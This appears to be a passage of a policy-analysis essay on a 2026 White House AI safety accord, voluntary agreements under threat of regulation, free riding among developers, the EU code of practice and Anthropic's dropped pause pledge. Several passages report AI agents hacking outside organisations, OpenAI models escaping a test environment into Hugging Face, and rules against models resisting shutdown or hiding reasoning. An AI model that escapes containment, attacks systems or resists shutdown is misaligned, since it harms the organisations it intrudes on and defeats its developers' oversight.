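Warner and Kennedy had both asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The ordinary process is much slower: a bill normally goes through a committee, then usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, a majority to pass, and finally approval by the House of Representatives and the president's signature. Senators often ask for unanimous consent knowing the request will fail, because it forces an opponent to object in public.

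A failed request is therefore poor evidence about how many senators support a bill. If each of the 100 senators independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the request would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent each, it would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Suppose an observer thought a federal law had a one in three chance, and that even a bill that would become law had a 95 per cent chance of meeting an objection. After an objection, the observer should lower the estimate only to about 32 per cent.

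It does show that no law was going to pass that week, when public alarm was at its height. Cruz, one of the objectors, chairs the Senate committee that handles much of the legislation on technology, so he could also slow a bill moving through the ordinary process. Kennedy, on the other side, belongs to the president's party, so the wish for some kind of AI law was not confined to the opposition.

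The people who would have to agree to a law provide better evidence about the threat of legislation. Overriding a veto from Trump would take two thirds of both chambers. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". He promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short of the accord, but the text that appeared later that day contained none.

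Legislators had drafted a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), dated 22 July. It defines the risks it targets as a model contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve help with a biological or other weapon, a model evading its developer's control, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The cyberattack category resembles what several agents did during the summer, but the definition covers such attacks only above the threshold of harm. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it.

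### Threats from outside Congress

A developer deciding whether to sign also had to consider state laws, since state legislatures had been passing AI laws while Congress had not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis that covers events through June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Unlike the federal bills, these state measures had passed, but if they mostly require what developers already do, they add little burden. The accord may in turn add little to the state laws, because its two central demands, internal controls and outside auditors, also appear in state and federal drafts, according to The News International.

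The federal government has meanwhile tried to remove the state laws through federal pre-emption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. An executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directed federal authorities to challenge certain state AI laws and raised the possibility of withholding federal money from states that kept them. The order works through the courts and the budget and does not itself repeal any state law. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would pre-empt state laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the framework in July as proposed and not enacted. Earlier attempts in Congress had also failed, and states were still legislating at the end of September.

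A threat gives a developer a reason to sign a deal only if signing makes the threatened event less likely. The White House could not promise that California or any other state would hold off, so a state law was mostly a cost that developers would bear whether or not they signed. Suppose a state law would cost a developer $30 million and has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If signing leaves that chance unchanged, the possible law adds nothing to what the developer would pay for an agreement. If signing halves the chance, it adds $3 million. A promise of federal pre-emption of state law would be worth up to the full expected cost of $6 million, but only Congress could reliably deliver it.

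Lawsuits were another source of pressure. OpenAI faced a class action in San Francisco over the best-known of the summer's incidents. The plaintiffs' lawyers, from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the firm Gerstein Harrow, alleged that the intrusion broke California's law on computer access and fraud, and argued that the model's autonomy was not a sufficient defence. State attorneys general can also sue under existing laws, as Florida's has done. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", in part because it is unclear which laws apply to harm done by chatbots.

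A developer that signs the accord remains subject to state laws and to lawsuits over past events. The prospect of future lawsuits gives developers a reason to install safeguards with or without an accord. Signing may slightly increase a company's legal exposure if courts come to treat the four layers as the industry's standard of care.

The executive branch may have had a stronger means of pressure than any of these. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of the release of powerful models through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. It says the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may have it. A government with that power doesn't need to threaten a law, since it can delay a company's next product within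 weeks. If the White House used this power to obtain signatures in September, it got very little in return. A later section discusses the power together with the executive order of June 2026.

### The task force and the December deadlines

Within a week of the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to continue the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

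The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for its work, ending in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses of AI that can help or harm, and how to keep models under control and hold someone accountable for them.

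The accord set no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and that evening the White House published deadlines that the companies had accepted. The table matches these deadlines to the four layers, using the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What each company accepted | What stays undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum has to be |
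| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size and its power to stop a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, when the audit must end and who sees the result |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

The pledges remained voluntary. Each company is to hire its auditor up to a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check, which is a little strange. The board review is weaker than the other pledges, since a company that tries to hold the meeting and fails has still kept its pledge. Only the roadmap has to be announced. Outsiders will learn about the team, the auditor and the standards only if the companies or the White House choose to tell them.

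One signatory's name also changed between the two documents. Most reports in September called Musk's company xAI, while Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* used SpaceXAI. The December document lists SpaceX, which Stan treats as one of the original six. This may matter for the fourth layer, since the independent committee would then come from the board of a company known mainly for rockets.

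### Two readings of the accord

Trump compared the document to "a constitution" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this as a declaration that the job was done. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, approved of the accord more cautiously, as a path towards a standard of self-regulation.

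Critics thought the accord did not address the causes of the problem. Alex Pascal, the Harvard critic quoted earlier, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk to Americans. An auditor can tell a company that its controls have failed, but the company still has to decide whether to repair them if the delay would help a rival.

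Amodei signed the pact and told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Amodei had campaigned for slower development, so his use of the phrase sounds like a request for stronger terms. But any signatory could use it, since it includes no next step or date.

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the accord. If no federal law was coming, the accord's defenders have a fair point that four layers of control with weak enforcement are better than nothing. But the summer's incidents and the approaching election might have moved Congress to act, in which case the accord may have relieved the pressure when it was most useful. This can happen in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, where officials put less effort into a bill once firms have visibly done something. The failed requests in the Senate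 cannot settle whether Congress would have acted, for the reasons given above.

### What the threat model predicts

Segerson and Miceli's model does not predict that talks will collapse when the threat is weak. In the quadratic example used earlier, a law would require the best level of abatement for society, which is 1, and the most abatement a firm will accept is the square root of the chance that the law passes.

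| Chance of a law | Least the regulator accepts | Most the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.10 |

The ceiling falls more slowly than the threat because the first steps are cheap. In the model, a firm facing a 1 per cent chance of a law will still do a tenth of what the law would require. The model therefore predicts an agreement of inexpensive measures, none of which would delay a product. The September text fits this prediction well. Setting up a committee and paying an auditor cost little compared with training a frontier model, and large developers already had staff doing some of this work.

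The accord's fit with the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model assumes a regulator that wants as much safety as it can get and a firm that resists. In September the president was asking for self-regulation, and the head of at least one signatory wanted the whole industry to slow down. If the White House did not ask for more, the meeting would have produced a weak text even if Congress had been ready to legislate. It is hard to tell from the document whether the developers refused stronger terms or nobody proposed them.

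The accord's wording is harder to explain under Glachant's version, in which no court enforces the agreement. With a 10 per cent chance of punishment after two years, and the other figures used earlier, a developer would keep only to abatement of about 0.20, against the 0.64 that a law would require. But it would sign anything, because signing and then defaulting would leave it no worse off than refusing to sign. The companies would therefore have had no reason to insist on "should". Either they avoided a firm promise because they expected that breaking it would hurt them with customers, staff or courts, or the White House was content with loose wording. If the first explanation is right, reputation gave the companies some incentive to keep their promises that the threat of legislation could not.

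The December deadlines may count against the threat model, because the companies accepted firmer terms than they had in September although Trump had not changed his position on a federal law. A broken promise is easier to notice when it has a date, so the deadlines do give the companies more reason to act.

The new terms count against the model only slightly, because they also cost little. The cost of forming a team and hiring an auditor would fall under the ceiling even if legislation were very unlikely. The threat of legislation may also have grown a little, since a task force with a charter and a February end date could recommend something stronger, and companies have reason to look cooperative until it reports. In December the companies did not accept a date for the auditors' findings, a duty to publish them, or a rule that a bad finding delays a release, which the model would also predict.

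Those more demanding terms would be a better test of the theory. If the six companies accept one of them in early 2027 while a federal law still looks unlikely, and then hold back a model because of it, the threat of legislation will have mattered less than the theory implies. If the 31 January deadline passes unmet and the White House does not respond, that would support the theory.

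## Why some developers stay outside an agreement

When a government drops a bill in return for an agreement, every firm that the bill would have covered escapes it, including firms that promised nothing. Those firms are free riders, because they benefit from the others' compliance without bearing its cost. Segerson and Miceli's basic model has only one firm, so it leaves no room for free riding. Dawson and Segerson studied a whole industry under threat of regulation and found that an agreement can hold despite free riders, but at a higher cost to society.

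In a 1997 survey, which Dawson and Segerson quote, the European Environment Agency found that free riding was common among small and medium-sized firms when a trade association made the agreement. The agency thought this might not do much harm to the environmental results, but could put the whole agreement at risk.

### Two firms and a tax

Dawson and Segerson begin with two identical firms. A firm that emits e units of pollution earns 100 − (10 − e)² dollars. If the regulator does nothing, each firm emits 10 units and earns $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. It will tax both firms $4 for every unit they emit unless they make this cut voluntarily.

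Under the tax, a firm cuts its emissions to 8, the point where one more unit of abatement would cost it $4. It then earns $96, pays $32 in tax and keeps $64. If both firms join the agreement, they also emit 8 each but pay no tax, so each keeps $96. If only one joins, the other still emits 10, and the participant must cut to 6 to meet the target. The participant then keeps $84 and the free rider $100.

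| Profits (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If firm 2 takes part, firm 1 earns 100 by staying out and 96 by joining, so it stays out. If firm 2 stays out, firm 1 takes part, because it earns 84 that way and would keep only 64 under the tax. So exactly one firm takes part, and total emissions are 6 + 10 = 16, as the regulator wanted. The participant would rather be the free rider, but if it left, both firms would pay the tax.

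The model doesn't predict which firm will take part. Even in a variant where one firm pays more than the other to reach any given level of emissions, either firm can end up making all the reductions.

The agreement costs society more than the tax. Under the tax, each firm gives up $4 of profit to cut its emissions, or $8 in total. Under the agreement, one firm makes the whole cut and gives up $16, because each further unit costs more than the last. The firms also pay $64 in tax, which is not a cost to society because the government receives it. But it does reduce what the firms keep, which is $128 together under the tax and $184 under the agreement. An industry therefore has good reason to lobby for an agreement even when a tax would cut the same pollution at a lower cost to society.

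### Larger industries

The general version has N identical firms, and participants share the necessary cuts equally. No court enforces the agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing. This means participants are at least as well off as they would be under the tax, none of them would gain by leaving, and no outsider would gain by joining.

Dawson and Segerson proved that a self-enforcing agreement that meets the target always exists. It includes just enough firms that taking part is no worse for them than paying the tax. If one more firm joined, any participant could leave without the agreement collapsing, so one of them would. At the minimum size, a single departure would make the agreement too expensive for the remaining firms, and the tax would be imposed.

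Suppose there are ten firms like the two above, with the same $4 tax and a target of 80 units instead of 100. If four firms take part, each cuts its emissions from 10 to 5 and earns $75, more than the $64 it would earn under the tax. Three firms would each have to cut to about 3.3 and would earn only $56, so they would rather pay the tax. The agreement therefore needs four firms, and the other six do nothing and earn $100 each. Abatement costs $100 in total, compared with $40 under the tax. With this profit formula and this target, about a third of the firms take part however many there are. In an earlier version of the paper, Dawson and Segerson likewise found that free riding doesn't necessarily get worse as an industry grows, although the loss to society does.

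A stricter target leaves less room for free riders because the agreement needs more of the firms to take part. If the ten firms had to halve their emissions, the tax would be $10 a unit and six of them would take part. If there were only two firms, both would take part, because a firm acting alone would have to stop emitting altogether and would earn nothing, compared with $25 under the tax. A demanding agreement can therefore hold together better than a modest one, which firms have a reason to leave because it can survive without several of them.

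The agreement can also fail. With ten firms, no firm can meet the target alone, so a firm has no reason to join if nobody else does. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to avoid this outcome, since none would be worse off under the agreement and some would be better off, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

Free riding also depends on the threatened policy being expensive. Suppose the regulator threatened a rule that each firm emit 8 units, with no tax. Each firm would earn $96 under that rule, so neither would accept $84 to spare the other from it. The agreement would fail unless both took part, and even then they would gain nothing from it.

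### When one firm cannot make up for another

In the example, the regulator cares only about total emissions, so a deeper cut at one factory makes up for no cut at the other. Frontier AI developers mostly can't offset each other's risks in this way. If one developer releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, another developer's extra testing of its own models does nothing to reduce the harm. A careful developer may help to build defences, though, and a holdout far behind the frontier adds less risk.

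Dawson and Segerson do not analyse this case, but their example can be extended to it with a small change. Suppose each firm has to cut to 8 units itself, and any holdout triggers the tax for both. The payoffs of (84, 100) and (100, 84) then both become (64, 64). A firm that leaves a full agreement now loses $32 instead of gaining $4, so full participation at (96, 96) is stable.

It is also stable for neither firm to take part. A firm that joins alone still pays the tax, so it gains nothing, and if it spent money on safeguards while waiting for the other, it is worse off than if it had stayed out. Each firm therefore wants to join only if it expects everyone else to. Full participation also becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If six developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of joining, all six would join only 53 per cent of the time.

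Another assumption in the example is that the government would carry out its threat over a single holdout. Let q be the chance that it would. If the other firm has joined, a firm can expect to earn 100 − 36q by staying out and 96 by joining, so it joins only if q is more than one in nine. In general, q has to exceed the cost of taking part divided by the cost of the law, which is another form of the earlier single-firm condition. If taking part cost $20 instead of $4, q would have to be more than about 56 per cent.

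A holdout has reasons to think q is low. Suppose five of six developers have signed. To punish the sixth, the government would have to impose a costly law on five companies that did what it asked, and they would probably join the holdout in lobbying against it. Ministers would also have to admit that an agreement they had announced as a success had failed. So a threat against the whole industry may be hardest to believe when only one developer is still deciding whether to sign.

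A threat aimed only at holdouts is easier to believe. If the $4 tax fell only on firms that stayed out, a holdout would keep $64 whatever the other firm did. A participant that only had to cut to 8 would keep $96, so both firms would join. Denmark's carbon tax worked roughly like this, with a lower rate for firms that signed an agreement. In the European Union, a developer that refuses the code of practice is still subject to the AI Act, which the code helps companies follow.

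### The most reluctant firm

A government that needs every developer to sign must offer terms that every developer will accept. Manzini and Mariotti (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, found that when an industry negotiates jointly with a regulator, the firm most hostile to regulation largely determines the deal.

Suppose five developers would each spend up to $50 million on safeguards and a sixth would spend no more than $20 million. If all six must accept the same terms, each will spend at most $20 million, for a total of $120 million. An agreement without the sixth could yield $250 million. This narrower agreement would clearly be better if the problem were pollution, but for AI it depends on how dangerous the sixth developer's models are. The other five's extra spending may do little good if the worst accident happens at the sixth.

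The origin of the September 2026 accord fits this finding. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, whose company had publicly refused the EU code the year before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had the conversation with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, where Huang helped gather support. Zuckerberg called the result "an accord that the whole industry could come to", a description consistent with terms written to suit the most reluctant company.

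But anyone who writes the first draft has some influence over the terms, whether or not they are hostile to regulation. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. And if the terms really were mild enough for the most reluctant company, it is strange that two of the largest companies at the lunch did not sign.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Stan notes that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch. Neither company appears to have explained its decision publicly, and Stan still listed neither among the signatories in December.

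The two companies are unlikely to have stayed out because of the cost of the safeguards. Both signed the White House commitments of 2023, and the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists both as full signatories of the EU code, whose safety chapter is much more detailed than the one-page accord. Two weeks before the lunch, Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct that bars its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

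A company may also stay out because it dislikes the wording, wants more time for legal review, or sees little benefit in signing. Public attention that summer was on incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, so Microsoft and Amazon may have had less need for a reassuring announcement. Their lesser importance as developers of frontier models is a doubtful explanation, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, did sign.

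Microsoft and Amazon seem to have lost almost nothing so far by staying out of the accord, which offers no rewards for joining. They don't have to hire an outside auditor, and if the accord makes a federal law less likely, they benefit as much as the signatories. In that sense they are free riders, although the free riders Dawson and Segerson describe do nothing at all, while these two companies have accepted obligations elsewhere. They also gain little from free riding, because a federal law is already unlikely.

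By staying outside the agreement, Microsoft and Amazon may lose some influence over the standards that the signatories are to work out. If courts adopt those standards, a judge could compare the two companies' conduct with rules their competitors wrote.

### Meta and xAI in Europe

The EU published its code of practice on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. On 18 July, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign, saying that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), Meta had already complained that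 the European Commission's work on general-purpose AI stifled innovation.

If Kaplan was right that the code goes further than the law, Meta's refusal is what the single-firm model predicts. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that following the code is adequate to show compliance with the Act. This doesn't establish whether Kaplan was right, because an adequate code can still require more than the law does.

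On 31 July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI said that it would sign only the code's chapter on safety and security, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's article of the same title, but it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). It accepted the part of the code that deals with catastrophic risk and rejected the parts that apply to every provider of general-purpose models. This suggests that putting safety, copyright and transparency into a single code can reduce the number of firms that sign up to the safety rules, unless firms can sign chapters separately.

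#### What refusal costs

A developer that refuses the code still has to obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a non-signatory has to report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, and explain how they satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) added that signatories could expect smaller fines. Because xAI signed one chapter, it has the extra work only for transparency and copyright.

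This threat was weak for the first year, because the obligations on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The American government also sided with the holdouts and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The stakes are now higher because the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that would evaluate the models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission therefore can't examine every holdout closely, so a promise of extra scrutiny is less of a deterrent.

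The first known test of these powers concerns two companies that signed the code. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. In November, the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Signing therefore does not spare a company from investigation when something goes wrong, which makes the promised benefit of lighter scrutiny look smaller. Meta, which did not sign, had disclosed an incident of its own that summer, but Euronews names only the other two. This doesn't show that refusing the code protects a company, since the incidents may have differed in seriousness.

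The Commission can punish a breach of the Act but not a refusal to join a voluntary code, and no penalty against Meta for refusing has become public. Outsiders cannot see how much extra paperwork, if any, Meta has had to do. The refusal did not hurt Meta's standing in Washington, where its chief executive was drafting the national accord fourteen months later.

#### Meta's position in late 2026

Meta does sign some agreements. In July 2026 it joined nearly 200 organisations in signing a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) dates the announcement to 31 July, two days before the legal duty to label such content became enforceable. Approaching enforcement alone doesn't explain why Meta signed this code and not the main one, because the main code's enforcement date was the same weekend and Meta was still missing from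 the European Commission's list in September. Meta may object to what the main code says, or it may expect labelling to be less burdensome.

A developer also loses little by waiting. The main code has no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, so Meta can join later if scrutiny becomes a burden. In the meantime it has less say in how the code develops, because the Commission invites signatories to consider updates, and signatories agree on how to apply the code through a task force with the AI Office.

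The American government had to ask Meta to submit its models for review, a request that Moon (2026) reported in June in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. Meta's choices matter more as its models improve. In October it said that a new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. If that is right, Meta, the most prominent holdout from the EU code, is now also one of the developers whose absence leaves the largest gap.

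### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then run and modify the model, and the developer can't monitor its use or take it back. These developers would have trouble keeping a promise to watch for misuse or withdraw a dangerous model, so they may stay out of agreements that require either. Some sign anyway. Mistral AI, a French company known for open-weight models, signed the whole EU code.

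Publishing weights doesn't free a frontier developer from the AI Act either. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta has published the weights of many earlier models, but in September it would not say whether it would publish those of its latest release, and in October it still had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's.

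The large Chinese developers have not signed the EU code either. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that had not signed, and none of them was on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. They don't appear to have given public reasons. Like Meta, they have to obey the Act for any model they offer in the EU, so not signing means the same extra paperwork there, but that matters little to a developer with little European business.

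All six signatories of the White House accord are American. The threat of an American law matters much less to a company that trains its models in China, though the United States can restrict what that company sells to Americans. If the rule that any holdout triggers the law counted Chinese developers, it would punish American companies for decisions they can't influence, and a Chinese competitor might even welcome the result. If the rule left them out, every American developer could sign and keep the agreement while a dangerous model came from somewhere else. An American statute would have much the same gap, so this is not a reason to prefer legislation to an agreement. Closing the gap would probably take a deal between the American and Chinese governments.

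## Why competing developers cannot easily promise restraint

American developers cannot easily promise each other to be careful, which makes the gap left by foreign developers matter more. A careful developer may lose its lead to a careless one, so restraint is hard to sustain alone, and American competition law makes joint promises risky.

### The race as a game

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes two developers racing for a prize worth 10,000. A careful developer needs about 100 rounds to reach it and pays 1 per round for precautions. A developer that skips the precautions works 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. The two also share an income of 4 per round from products they sell during the race.

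Two careful developers finish together and split the prize, so each earns 51 per round after costs. If only one rushes, it takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time and, barring disaster, earns about 152 per round. With a 50% chance of disaster, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Payoffs (A, B) | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 51, 51 | 1, 76 |
| A rushes | 76, 1 | 39, 39 |

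Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to rush. If B is careful, A earns 76 by rushing and 51 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 39 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A therefore earns more by rushing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 39, although both would earn 51 if they were careful. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful would not hold unless someone enforced it, because each developer would break it even if it knew the other would keep its own.

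The developers' incentives depend on the risk of disaster. Below about 34 per cent, they do better when both rush than when both are careful. Between there and about 67 per cent, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do better if both were careful, but each gains by rushing. Above 67 per cent, a developer no longer gains by rushing when its rival is careful. At 70 per cent, rushing gives it a payoff of 46, compared with 51 for being careful. But being careful while the other rushes still yields almost nothing, so each developer will hold back only if it expects the other to, which game theorists call an assurance game. At a 70 per cent risk, a developer must be at least 81 per cent sure that its rival will be careful before caution is the better choice, compared with only 17 per cent at a 90 per cent risk.

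Developers who think the danger is extreme mainly need a way to check on each other, while those who think it is moderate also need penalties. Developers also have to agree on how great the danger is. If one puts the risk at 50 per cent and its rival puts it at 70, the first will rush regardless, and the second will expect this and rush too.

Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A developer in an assurance game would say this sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma could also say it because it would like its rivals to stop. Only an actual arrangement for checking compliance would show which kind of developer had made the statement.

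Firms in a prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate because they will meet again and can punish a firm that cheats. That works badly in a race with a decisive winner, since the loser may have no later chance to retaliate. If the lead in AI keeps passing from one firm to another, restraint should be easier to sustain than in such a race.

### Penalties for broken pledges

Han and colleagues compare two systems of penalties that slow developers down. The first penalises any developer that rushes, while the second penalises only those that rush after pledging to be careful.

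Penalising everyone works badly when the risk of disaster is below about a third, because both developers would then earn more by rushing. A severe penalty that is easy to impose would force them into caution that helps neither. A regulator could avoid this by penalising only dangerous races, but it would have to know how dangerous a race was before the race ended.

The pledge system does not require that knowledge. Each developer may pledge to be careful, and the pledges take effect only if both make them. A developer that refuses can rush without penalty, but its rival then rushes too. With a 50% chance of disaster, the refuser earns 39 instead of the 76 it would have earned against a careful rival. Two developers that keep their pledges earn 51 each. The only remaining way to earn 76 is to pledge and then rush, so the penalty can apply only to developers that break their pledges.

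Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the most successful. At low risk, most refuse to pledge and rush openly. As the risk rises into the range of the dilemma, most pledge, keep their word and punish those who don't. At still higher risk, most are careful without pledging. When the risk is 60 per cent, allowing pledges reduces rushing for most strengths of penalty. At 75 and 90 per cent, most developers are careful whether or not they can pledge.

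Cheating returns when the penalty for breaking a pledge is weak. In the paper's favourable case, punishing slows the punisher from a speed of 1 to 0.7 and the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher pulls ahead. If punishing instead slows the punisher by a full unit, the punisher stops while the cheat keeps moving, and some developers then pledge in bad faith. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, with similar results.

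It isn't obvious who could slow down a frontier AI developer that broke its promise. A government could delay its releases or limit its access to computing power, but rivals can do little beyond damaging its reputation. The number of developers also matters. With two, the threat to rush if the other refuses to be cautious is a good deterrent. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more developers, but if all six signatories of the September accord made their caution depend on everyone else's, a single refusal could release the other five from their commitments.

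The paper's warning about over-regulation also depends on whom a disaster harms. In the model, the reckless developer loses its winnings and nobody else is harmed, which is why rushing can look beneficial at a 30 per cent risk. If a disaster also did the public as much harm as the prize is worth, rushing would benefit society only below a risk of about 17 per cent. If the public's loss were ten times the prize, the limit would be about 3 per cent. For the catastrophes that worry governments, the range of risks in which penalising everyone does harm is probably small.

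### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once made a promise that did not depend on its rivals. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's safety framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was less direct: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

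Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise because of a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

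Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold (see the next section), federal politics had turned against safety rules, and a single company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

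The new policy contains promises that depend on competitors, much like the pledges in Han and colleagues' model:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their safeguards and delay until it does.
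- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commits Anthropic to delaying in a close race with at least one careless rival, when a developer loses most by holding back. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, and according to the policy, in many cases it won't have enough information. An April 2026 update clarified that the company can pause whenever it thinks fit, but does not commit it to doing so (Anthropic, 2026).

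Critics saw Anthropic's easing of its safety restrictions as a broken commitment. In the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that some outsiders now thought developers' safety pledges worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. An executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

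Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before rivals had forced it to choose. That supports the critics, since such a promise is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes hard. However, in the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that stays careful while its rival rushes earns 1 instead of 39. Few rivals or officials would have relied on a promise to accept that result, so dropping it may have removed less protection than it seemed to.

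### Pauses without an agreement

Within months, both leading developers had paused some training anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI had committed in that framework to pause development at that level (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

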